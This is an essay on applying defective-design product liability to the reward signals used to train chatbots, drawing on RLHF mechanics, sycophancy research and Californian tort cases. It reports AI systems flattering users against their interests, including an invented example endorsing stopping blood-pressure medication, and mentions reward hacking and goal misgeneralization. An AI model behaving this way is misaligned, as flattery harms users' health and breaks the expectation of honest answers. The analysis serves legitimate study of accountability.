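# Regulating what an AI system is trained to optimize: defective-design law, reward signals and proof in court

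## How training objectives work, and where law can intervene

A training objective is what a developer sets a training run to maximize. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, it consists mainly of the scores the model's answers receive during training and how much weight the developer gives each score. Training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well, so the choice of scores affects how the finished model talks to everyone who uses it.

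Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for injuries their products cause. Under its rules on defective design, a court can find fault with the design of a car or a drill, not only with the particular unit that hurt someone. The question here is whether courts and regulators can judge a training objective in the same way. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that developers document their choice of rewards, partly for the use of courts and regulators. It also linked "reward hacking", in which a system earns high scores in a way its designers did not intend, to foreseeability and product liability.

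### How developers train a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably give helpful answers to questions.

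Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model that habit. People or existing models write good responses to a range of prompts, and the new model learns to imitate those responses. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recipes from ChatGPT's early days used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, a later recipe that its makers published in full, used about a million.

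Pretraining and fine-tuning have fairly simple objectives. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next word of a text, and in fine-tuning it learns to reproduce example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide what counts as good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's list of things to score includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company says the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

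Some reward signals come from a fixed check, such as a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution. Others come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Users also supply reward signals when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Current practice is more complicated than three successive stages. Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training, and that several developers train a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, before combining their skills in one model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Anyone who refers in court to "the training objective" of such a model will probably mean many objectives, and will have to identify which one caused the harm.

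### The reward formula

Within a single run of reinforcement learning, the standard objective is a weighted sum with something taken off:

**total reward = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … − (β × drift)**

Each *s* is a reward signal, the score that one test gives an answer, and each *w* is that signal's reward weight. Drift measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. It is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives an answer minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it, averaged over the current model's own answers. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily drift is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model to increase its reward. The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes.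 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit those errors.

In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral published the point values it used to train one of its models. An answer in the wrong format scored zero and was not graded further. An answer in the right format got 0.1, plus 0.9 if it was correct and another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and reply were all in the same language. Answers near or over the length limit lost up to 0.1. Correctness therefore earned nine times as many points as format. In *Magistral* the weights are built into the point values, whereas *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) writes them as separate multipliers on correctness, length and format, which would make them easier for an outsider to find and dispute.

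Mistral also removed the drift penalty, reasoning that the model moved a long way regardless and that the calculation took too much computing power. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left it out too. The penalty, which is the last term of the formula, is therefore a design choice like the others.

An invented example shows how one weight can decide which answer gets the higher reward. A man tells a chatbot that he feels well and plans to stop taking his prescribed blood-pressure tablets. An honest answer explains that feeling well doesn't mean he can stop, and tells him to ask his doctor first. It scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval. A flattering answer praises him for listening to his body. It is well written but leaves out the danger, so it scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If the quality weight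 is 1, the approval weight is *w*, and we ignore drift, the honest answer totals 0.9 + 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when 0.5*w* exceeds 0.3, which happens when *w* is above 0.6.

| Approval weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.96 | Honest |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.14 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.32 | Flattering |

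The amount of drift allowed, which β controls, determines how strongly the model favours the higher-reward answer. In theory, the optimal model under the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose these are the only two possible answers and the starting model flatters 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, an approval weight of 0.4 cuts flattery to about 8%, while a weight of 0.8 raises it to about 40%. With β at 0.02 and the weight still at 0.8, flattery reaches 97%, even though nobody wrote an instruction to flatter.

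*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The researchers took questions in which the user voiced a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

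Leading developers' private reward models may do better than these public ones. Still, the result complicates the invented example, where flattery entered through a signal openly named "approval". In the experiment, it was already inside the reward model, probably because the people whose choices trained it preferred agreeable answers. An investigator who read only the names and weights of the signals would miss it. Flattery can also come from the weights themselves, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a decision to weight user satisfaction more heavily.

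### Wanted, coded, learned and published

People arguing about what a developer "trained its model to do" tend to confuse four things: the objective the developer wanted, the objective it coded, the behaviour the model learned, and the behaviour specification the developer published.

The wanted objective is an intention, such as sound medical information for patients. The coded objective is the set of signals and weights that actually ran. The two can differ widely, as a small research project shows. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward based on length (with full marks at 50 words), variety of vocabulary and a bonus for punctuation, with a deduction for answers under five words. The paper states that the reward does not measure medical correctness or safety, and that the model must get its facts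 from earlier training. A developer that said only that it had trained a model "for better medical explanations" would be truthful about its goal but would reveal very little about what it coded. For this reason, the template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has designers state the goal in words and then separately list the measures in the reward signal.

A model can learn something other than its coded objective, because training tests it only on the training prompts, and more than one habit can earn full marks there. The standard illustration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, is a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals went together during training and earned the same scores, so the difference showed only afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization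 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that this can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave examples from several kinds of deep-learning system. A chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If honest answers about medicines earned high scores only on prompts that asked a direct question, the model might learn to warn people who ask and to encourage people who merely mention their plans.

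Training data and the starting model also affect how a system behaves. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced odd behaviour in leading and open models to accidental patterns in the training data, which developers assemble from many sources and may never check as a whole. Some models had learned to reject true statements. When the researchers removed examples of rejecting false statements, or added examples of accepting true ones, the habit weakened. The effects of a reward can also spread beyond the setting in which the developer applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the goblin metaphors of one ChatGPT personality turned up in ordinary answers. A reward's effect also depends on the starting model. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward that favours agreement has almost no effect where the starting model is already sure of its answer whatever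 the user believes. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) listed separating the effects of the objective from those of the data among the problems that still needed new research.

The published specification is a further step removed from the training objective. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of present behaviour, and that it deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe. OpenAI attributes the mismatch between the Spec and its models partly to the fact that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the Spec forbids, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

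Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the mismatch with 596 test prompts. GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts were simple everyday ones, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The scores also don't reflect how serious a breach is. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating danger.

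A claimant can use a transcript and a published specification together to prove a broken promise, or at least a missed target, but not to show whether a reward weight, a batch of data or an accident of generalization caused it. In the Model Spec, OpenAI makes a commitment that directly concerns the coded objective. It says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site, but nobody can check this by reading the Spec.

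### Three points at which law can intervene

Suppose the man with the tablets received the flattering answer, stopped taking them, and had a stroke a month later. His lawyers could challenge the answer, a feature of the product, or the training objective.

If the plaintiffs challenge the answer itself, they would argue that it was dangerous advice, and their main evidence would be the transcript and the medical record. Winning would bring compensation and perhaps a block on similar replies, but it would not change the underlying tendency. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes, so the developer could plausibly describe the reply as one bad answer among many good ones.

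A complaint about a product feature concerns the parts of the product outside the model. The same report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. The lawyers might argue that the product needed a filter to catch talk of stopping medication, or that its memory of earlier chats caused it to echo the man's enthusiasm. Outsiders can observe much of this by using the product, and a developer can often fix it quickly. But such a fix leaves the model's tendencies unchanged, and another company that builds a health app on the same model gets those tendencies without the filter.

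If plaintiffs target the training objective, they would argue, for example, that the developer gave user approval a weight of 0.8 when it could have chosen 0.4. Their evidence would be the company's internal reward signals, weights and test results. The remedy would be to retrain the model or return to a checkpoint (a saved copy) from before the change. Either remedy would affect every product built on the model.

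That reach is the best reason to look at the objective. The report put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion in early 2026, and a developer sets a reward weight once for all of a model's users. The harm may also be visible only across many conversations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. At 25%, a million conversations seeking relationship guidance would include about 250,000 sycophantic ones. Most would injure nobody, few would reach a lawyer, and a court hearing cases one at a time would never see the overall rate.

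The first argument against legal intervention in training objectives is that companies keep much of their training secret. The report finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, though it grants that trade secrets sometimes justify this. Lambert also notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. A legal claim that depends on a number nobody outside the company has seen is expensive to bring and easy to get wrong.

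The other objection is that only harm matters to the injured. The man's stroke is equally bad whether the flattery came from an approval weight of 0.8 or from stray training data. If a reckless objective hurts no one, no one has an injury to sue over, and even a careful objective can produce a deadly answer. A court that forces the weight down after one stroke also changes the answers everyone else receives, including people the approval signal was helping. The signal can help because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong.

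Secrecy seems the less serious obstacle, since courts and regulators can sometimes compel disclosure. The gap between coded and learned behaviour is harder to overcome, because a claimant who obtained every reward weight would still have to connect one of them to a particular reply. A regulator, however, could examine a reward weight, and the behaviour that tends to follow from it, before any reply had led someone to stop taking their tablets.

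## What makes a design defective, and what counts as the design of a trained model

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from the maker's intended design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. The third kind is a failure to warn users about a danger they would not notice themselves.

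A single car can have both a manufacturing defect and a design defect. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a Supreme Court of California case, the left front wheel of the Camaro that Terri Soule was driving broke loose in a collision. She argued that the wheel had crushed the floor upwards into her feet and broken her ankles. She alleged a manufacturing defect in the bracket that held the wheel, which had a weak weld. She also alleged a design defect, because the position of the bracket and the shape of the frame did nothing to stop the wheel travelling backwards once the bracket failed. General Motors (GM) could have fixed the weld by welding better, but it would have had to change the car's design to move the bracket.

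A reward weight that teaches a chatbot to flatter resembles the bracket more than the weld, because every copy of the model comes from the same training. The resemblance is imperfect, though. Soule's lawyers could point to a bracket on the car. Someone who took a chatbot apart would find its parameters, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts, and no reward weight among them. (Engineers also call parameters "weights", but they are not reward weights.)

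### How courts judge a design

The standard American text on defective design is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Courts don't have to follow it. Under the rule, as quoted in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), a design is defective when the seller could have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm" by adopting "a reasonable alternative design", and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant has to prove both parts. As Herbosch points out, a product can be reasonably safe even if a safer design was available.

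Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists factors that the Restatement's commentary allows courts to consider, including how serious and how likely the harm was, what warnings came with the product, what consumers expected, the strengths and weaknesses of the actual and alternative designs, the cost of the improvement and any industry standards. Lawyers call weighing these factors the "risk-utility test". Sharkey reports that most American courts now use some version of it, but that the Restatement's strict requirement of an alternative design has not been widely adopted.

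California's rule is more generous to claimants. It matters in practice because claimants have filed several injury suits against OpenAI in Californian courts (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). The rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). In 1970 Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. As he raised lumber on sloping ground, the load seemed to tip and his co-workers shouted at him to jump. Falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away.

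Barker's experts said the loader should have had outriggers (stabilising arms that reach the ground), a roll bar, seat belts, a self-locking levelling lever and a "park" position. The maker's experts replied that the loader was stable on suitable ground and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury found for the maker by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had told the jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which required Barker to prove too much.

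The court then set out two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, the claimant shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, California's version of risk-utility, a design that meets those expectations is still defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

The risk-benefit test also moves part of the burden of proof to the maker. Under the rule quoted in *Moreno v. Fey Manufacturing Corp* (1983), a later Californian appeal, the claimant has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the maker loses. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, has jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and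 the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. In a case about a training objective, the claimant would still have to show that the objective caused the injury, which may be very hard. But the developer, which holds the training records, would have to justify the objective.

California also lets juries judge a design with hindsight, whereas the Restatement counts only foreseeable risks. If a developer could not have known when it trained a model that an approval signal would lead to dangerous flattery, it would have a good defence under the Restatement but a much weaker one in California. Even in California, the safer alternative must have been feasible at the time.

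A claimant cannot always choose the consumer expectations test. At Soule's trial, experts argued about metallurgy, biomechanics and crash simulations. Her experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far a loose wheel could travel. GM's experts replied that the Mustang's design did not suit the Camaro and was not clearly safer in every kind of collision. The Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should not have let the jury decide such a complex question by ordinary expectations, though the error was harmless and Soule kept her $1.65 million. The court recalled an earlier case in which a passenger thrown from her seat on a bus complained that no grab bar was within reach. Photographs of the bus were enough evidence in that case, because riding a bus is a common experience.

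*Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999) quotes the resulting rule that the consumer expectations test is for cases in which users' "everyday experience" shows that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions, whatever experts think of the design's merits.

Under that rule, the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets might be able to use the consumer expectations test to challenge the answer he received. Jurors may not need an expert to tell them that a chatbot should not congratulate a patient for giving up prescribed medicine, but they would need one to decide whether an approval weight of 0.8 was too high. A claim about the training objective therefore fits the risk-benefit test better, even if the claimant also relies on consumer expectations.

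### Judging the product or judging the developer

In principle, strict liability depends on whether the product is defective, even if its maker was careful. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California said that jurors must "focus on the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". Suppose a developer tests an approval signal for months and consults doctors, but still releases a model that encourages patients to stop their medicine. The developer might defeat a negligence claim, which concerns its conduct, and still be strictly liable for the model. Another developer that guesses at its reward weights and happens to release a safe model has been careless, but it isn't strictly liable because the model isn't defective.

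Sharkey gives three reasons why courts adopted strict liability for manufacturing defects. Makers were best able to prevent the defects, they could spread the cost of injuries across all their customers, and injured people found it very hard to prove what had gone wrong on an assembly line. Proof is at least as hard for someone injured by a chatbot, who has even less chance of learning how the developer trained it.

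Strict liability for design defects, however, is less strict than its name suggests. Herbosch describes the risk-benefit test as mainly a test of reasonableness, and Ramakrishnan also considers it close to negligence. A jury that asks whether a different reward weight was feasible, and what it would have cost, is considering much of what it would consider in deciding whether the developer acted reasonably. In California, strict liability and negligence claims still differ in the burden of proof and the use of hindsight.

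Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main basis for claims against the developers of general-purpose models, partly because it covers more than product liability, which applies only to products that somebody sells or distributes. Product liability does not cover a model stolen from a poorly guarded server, or one that its developer uses only internally.

Ramakrishnan also worries that product law could misdirect jurors' attention. If a company tests too little and releases a model with a dangerous habit that nobody looked for, the complaint is about the testing, and an instruction about "an alternative design" may confuse the jury. The failure might also be in monitoring, as when a company's software flags suspicious conversations but its staff don't review them. A negligence instruction lets jurors consider design, testing and monitoring together, and it applies to bystanders as readily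 as to customers.

This argument is strong for testing and monitoring but weaker for reward weights. Someone chose each reward weight, and jurors could compare it with obvious alternatives without first having to work out the company's procedures. In another article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Sharkey argues that developers' choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing can all support a product claim.

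Claimants in many states can sue for both negligence and defective design, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, but failing to prove a defect may also defeat the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors*, a case Ramakrishnan cites, a California appeal court reasoned that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, GM could not have been negligent in designing it. A claimant who expects to prove carelessness but not a defect therefore takes a risk by pleading both.

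### What is the design of a trained model?

Herbosch describes a broad and a narrow view of the product. On the broad view, the training process is part of the product and of its design. On the narrow view, the product is only the parameters and the operations that turn an input into an output, and training is part of its manufacture. Herbosch thinks the right view probably depends on the case, for example on whether the developer or the customer did most of the training.

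The training objective can reasonably be considered a trained model's design. People choose it, they can write it down, it applies to every copy of the model, and they could have chosen a different one. But unlike an engineer's drawing, it does not show the finished object. What a model learns also depends on the data and the starting model, and one model may have been trained on many objectives.

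A training objective is like the temperature a steelmaker specifies for heat-treating a blade. The temperature is not part of the blade, but if every blade shatters because the maker specified the wrong one, a court could reasonably call that a design defect.

Training data is harder to classify. On the narrow view, Herbosch compares it to a component used in production, so poor data would be a manufacturing defect, as poor metal in a weld would be. Herbosch recommends that courts consider treating poor data, or even inadequate training generally, as a manufacturing defect, because developers would then often be liable no matter how careful they had been, but acknowledges that no established case law does this.

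The recommendation makes sense as a way to give developers better incentives, but it does not fit the definition of a manufacturing defect well. A bad weld is a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the maker intended. If a developer deliberately chose a data set and trained on exactly that set, nothing departed from the plan, even if the data was poor. Herbosch also includes different training data among the possible alternative designs, which treats data selection as a design choice.

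The idea works better for accidents. If a developer's plan excluded a collection of joke medical advice, but a clerical error let it into the training data, the resulting model would depart from the plan. Every copy would have the same fault, but that should not matter, just as it would not matter if a damaged mould had spoiled a factory's whole production run.

The product that ships contains the parameters but not the reward. Product liability requires the defect to have been present when the product passed to the buyer, and a habit of flattery is in the parameters at that point. The difficulty is that nobody wrote the parameters, and a claimant could hardly propose a better value for any one of them. Ramakrishnan describes pretraining as an automated search in which they are "discovered rather than designed".

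But a claimant could propose a complete set of parameters as the alternative design, such as a checkpoint from before an update that made the model more sycophantic, instead of proposing changes one number at a time. Ramakrishnan's description also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which the developer decides what counts as a good answer. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the standing written instructions a deployed model receives, can be part of the design, and gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to put great weight on pleasing the user. If that instruction is part of the design, there is a strong argument that a deliberate reward for pleasing the user is too. The best reply is that the system prompt still operates when someone uses the model, while the reward operated only during training.

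The remaining candidate is the whole deployed system, including the parameters, system prompt, filters, memory and interface. This reading is closest to *Barker*, where the experts argued about the loader as a complete machine, with or without outriggers. It is also fair to developers, because a good filter can make a flawed model safe enough.

However, the boundary of a system is not always clear. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate model that monitors all of a company's other models for misuse but sends nothing back to them, and doubts that this monitor would be part of any product the company sold. When other companies build on a model, it becomes part of many systems and is more like a component of each. Sharkey notes that a developer may be liable for supplying a defective component.

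The most workable answer is to separate the product from the plan used to make it. The defect must be in what the developer supplied, meaning the tendencies of the model or system that people used. The training objective is part of the plan that produced those tendencies, and an obvious place to look for an alternative design. A court that took this view could hear evidence about reward weights without deciding that a reward weight is a product. It would also reject a claim about a reckless objective if the resulting model behaved safely, which suits a body of law about products.

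Courts would need to judge a model's tendencies because one bad answer is weak evidence of a defect. Nguyen notes that risk-utility analysis concerns a whole product line over a substantial period. A model that gives dangerous encouragement in one health conversation in ten million may be as safe as anyone could make it, but one that does so in one in a hundred probably is not.

Looking at a model's tendencies also helps answer the objection that a developer cannot predict or fully control what an autonomous system will do. Herbosch observes that tort law requires only the general category of harm to be foreseeable. A developer that rewards user approval can foresee that the model will flatter users, even if it cannot foresee which conversation will injure someone. Users choose when to rely on a chatbot, which may reduce the damages they can recover, but they do not control the reward used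 to train it.

### When an answer breaks the developer's own specification

A behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec might seem to let claimants prove a defect without seeing any reward weights. If the specification is the "intended design", an answer that contradicts it departs from that design and is therefore a manufacturing defect. The developer would then be liable "even though all possible care was exercised", in the words of the Restatement, which Herbosch quotes.

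In most cases this argument should fail. The specification states an aim, while the plan for building the model consists of the objective, the data and the starting model. If the developer followed that plan exactly and the model flatters people, the fault is in the plan. GM's engineers presumably wanted to protect drivers' ankles in a collision, but that did not make the position of the Camaro's bracket a manufacturing defect. Herbosch wants more strict liability for developers but accepts that the law currently treats errors from AI's inherent imperfection as design defects.

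The shortcut would also discourage developers from publishing clear specifications. Guo and Wolfe's tests showed that even OpenAI's newer models sometimes break the Model Spec. If every breach were a manufacturing defect, OpenAI would be strictly liable for any injury a breach caused. It could most easily protect itself by publishing a vaguer document with fewer safety commitments.

The better approach is to classify the defect by its cause. Suppose the same flattering answer about blood-pressure tablets came about in different ways:

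| What happened | Closest category |
|---|---|
| The developer chose an approval weight of 0.8, and training used it | Design defect |
| The developer chose 0.4, but a coding error made it 0.8 | Manufacturing defect |
| The developer approved one checkpoint, but its servers loaded another | Manufacturing defect |
| The developer knew that the model often flattered patients and did not tell users | Warning defect, and perhaps a design defect |
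| The model flatters extremely rarely, and no feasible change would have helped | Probably no defect |

The coding error is the clearest case of a manufacturing defect in training, because the developer wrote down one objective and ran another. The written configuration is an actual design specification, and a court can compare the training run with it. Without the developer's internal records, though, no one could tell the error from a deliberate choice of 0.8.

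A published specification can still help a claimant who alleges a design defect. In *Campbell v. General Motors Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court of California explained that a manufacturer that puts a product on the market implies that it is safe for the tasks it was designed to do. The consumer expectations test rests on that implied promise, and a public statement that a chatbot will not flatter its users makes the promise more specific. Under the risk-benefit test, a developer that had made such a statement would also struggle to defend flattery as a benefit of its product.

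### Defining a defect by malfunction

Courts could avoid some of these problems by defining a defect as a malfunction instead of a departure from a blueprint. One reason to do so is the way developers express safety goals. An airbag's maker specifies when it should inflate, so an airbag can meet its specification and still leave a passenger hurt. A chatbot's developer may write a goal that describes the safe outcome itself, such as "do not encourage self-harm". If courts treat that goal as the blueprint, every failure departs from it, and a developer that adopts more safety goals risks more liability. Under a malfunction standard based on consumer expectations, the developer would be liable only if the model was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

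The weakness of this proposal is that it relies on expectations. Nguyen argues that people may have no real expectations about how a complex AI system should perform, or may have unrealistic ones because of hype. Accurate expectations can also be a problem, because once a failure is common knowledge, a court may decide that users accepted the risk. A company could then reduce its liability by disclosing a danger that it could have fixed cheaply.

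The Supreme Court of California had a similar concern in *Barker*. It recalled that it had already refused to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce the maker's responsibility, and had held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though the hole was obvious. By the same reasoning, a notice that a chatbot sometimes flatters its users should not excuse a reward that the developer could easily have changed.

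Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule within negligence law. The rule could apply when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it violates a clear safety expectation. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, and the jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan's examples include a model that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a user's delusions that he is in danger from people close to him.

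Such a rule would help people who cannot obtain a developer's training records. It would give developers less reason to change the training objective, because a jury could find for the claimant without examining the reward that made the answer likely, and the developer might respond by adding a filter. It would also do little for someone whose chatbot agreed for months that their symptoms were nothing to worry about, since any single reply might not look like a malfunction. The risk-benefit test would suit that person's complaint better, because the complaint is about the model's general tendency to agree.

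## Whether courts accept a claim about a training objective as a product claim

The man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets can argue about reward weights only if his case survives the developer's early defences. A developer can argue that software is not a product, that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for other people's content. Developers usually raise these defences before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy. A ruling for the plaintiff at this stage only allows the case to continue.

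The leading rulings concern apps and social media features, so applying them to a reward signal involves some guesswork.

### Software as a product

The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and some other intangible things also count if people distribute and use them in much the same way, but services do not.

Courts have also separated a product from the information in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people who had relied on a book to pick wild mushrooms fell ill and sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the information in the book was not a product, though the paper might be. But in 1985 a California appeals court applied product liability to an aviation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. The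 flattering answer about tablets looks more like the mushroom book than the chart because it is advice in ordinary prose.

*Hardin v. PDX* (2014), another California appeal, is a better precedent for someone challenging the reward. A patient went blind after taking a drug whose printed information lacked the manufacturer's most serious warning. The maker of the pharmacy's software had altered the program so that pharmacies could print a shortened version of the drug information. The plaintiffs argued that the defective product was the program, not the information it produced, and the court let the claim continue without deciding whether it was right. A plaintiff challenging an approval signal would similarly argue that training taught the model to leave out warnings, whichever drug the user asked about.

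In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida applied a similar distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Conway allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also let claims against Google proceed, because its alleged involvement in the underlying language model supported the theory that it had helped to integrate its models into the app. A developer that supplies a model to another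 company's app could therefore face a claim.

A reward for agreement fits both sides of Conway's distinction between a chatbot's design and what it says. The developer chooses the reward before any conversation, which makes it look like design, but it affects users only through what the chatbot says. The defendants settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the distinction.

In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court had already dismissed product claims by children and parents against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over features they called addictive. Kuhl held that the platforms were not products. They were neither tangible nor similar to tangible goods, partly because their algorithms adapted the service to each user. She also found a platform's necessary functions hard to define, which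 made it hard to weigh risks against benefits, and she saw the companies' dealings with users as a continuing course of conduct carried out through algorithms. The companies called their platforms "products", but she gave that no weight. She allowed a claim for ordinary negligence and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks.

Kuhl's point about adaptation has less force against a training objective, since every user of a model gets the same parameters, shaped by the same reward signals. But it has some force, because Kuhl accepted the plaintiffs' allegation that each platform applied a common algorithm to everyone and still concluded that users did not receive a uniform product. A developer could add that memory and personal settings make each person's chatbot different. The plaintiff would have to reply that the complaint is about the tendency all the chatbots share.

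Her point about function is harder to answer. People use a loader to lift lumber, but they use chatbots for homework, legal questions, companionship and much else. An approval signal that makes a chatbot a worse source of medical advice may make it a better companion, and jurors would have to decide how much that benefit counts.

In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, asked whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible product, and declined to classify whole platforms. She found that parental controls and age verification did, so product claims about them could go ahead. This approach suits a plaintiff who wants to isolate one design choice. But an approval signal is harder to compare with something physical than a parental lock is. The nearest equivalent may be the heat treatment of a blade.

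A plaintiff who loses this argument in California can still sue for negligence, as Kuhl's ruling shows. But *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof and its use of hindsight apply to strict product liability, not negligence. The man with the tablets would therefore have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably when it chose the weight.

### Answers as protected speech

The First Amendment limits the damages courts can award for speech as well as the laws legislatures can pass. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed a song's lyrics for a suicide, because the plaintiffs could not show that the music was intended to cause listeners' imminent suicide. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), however, the Supreme Court of California held a radio station liable for a death in a car crash after its cash-prize contest sent listeners racing through city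 streets. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because a defendant caused it with words.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was speech. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to hold this "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced. Goldman's critical reading of the order, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, draws attention to the words "at this stage". Conway had postponed the issue, and the case settled before she returned to it. The issue has come up again in a federal case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack has urged the court to reject a First Amendment defence. OpenAI also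 seeks dismissal on foreseeability grounds, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

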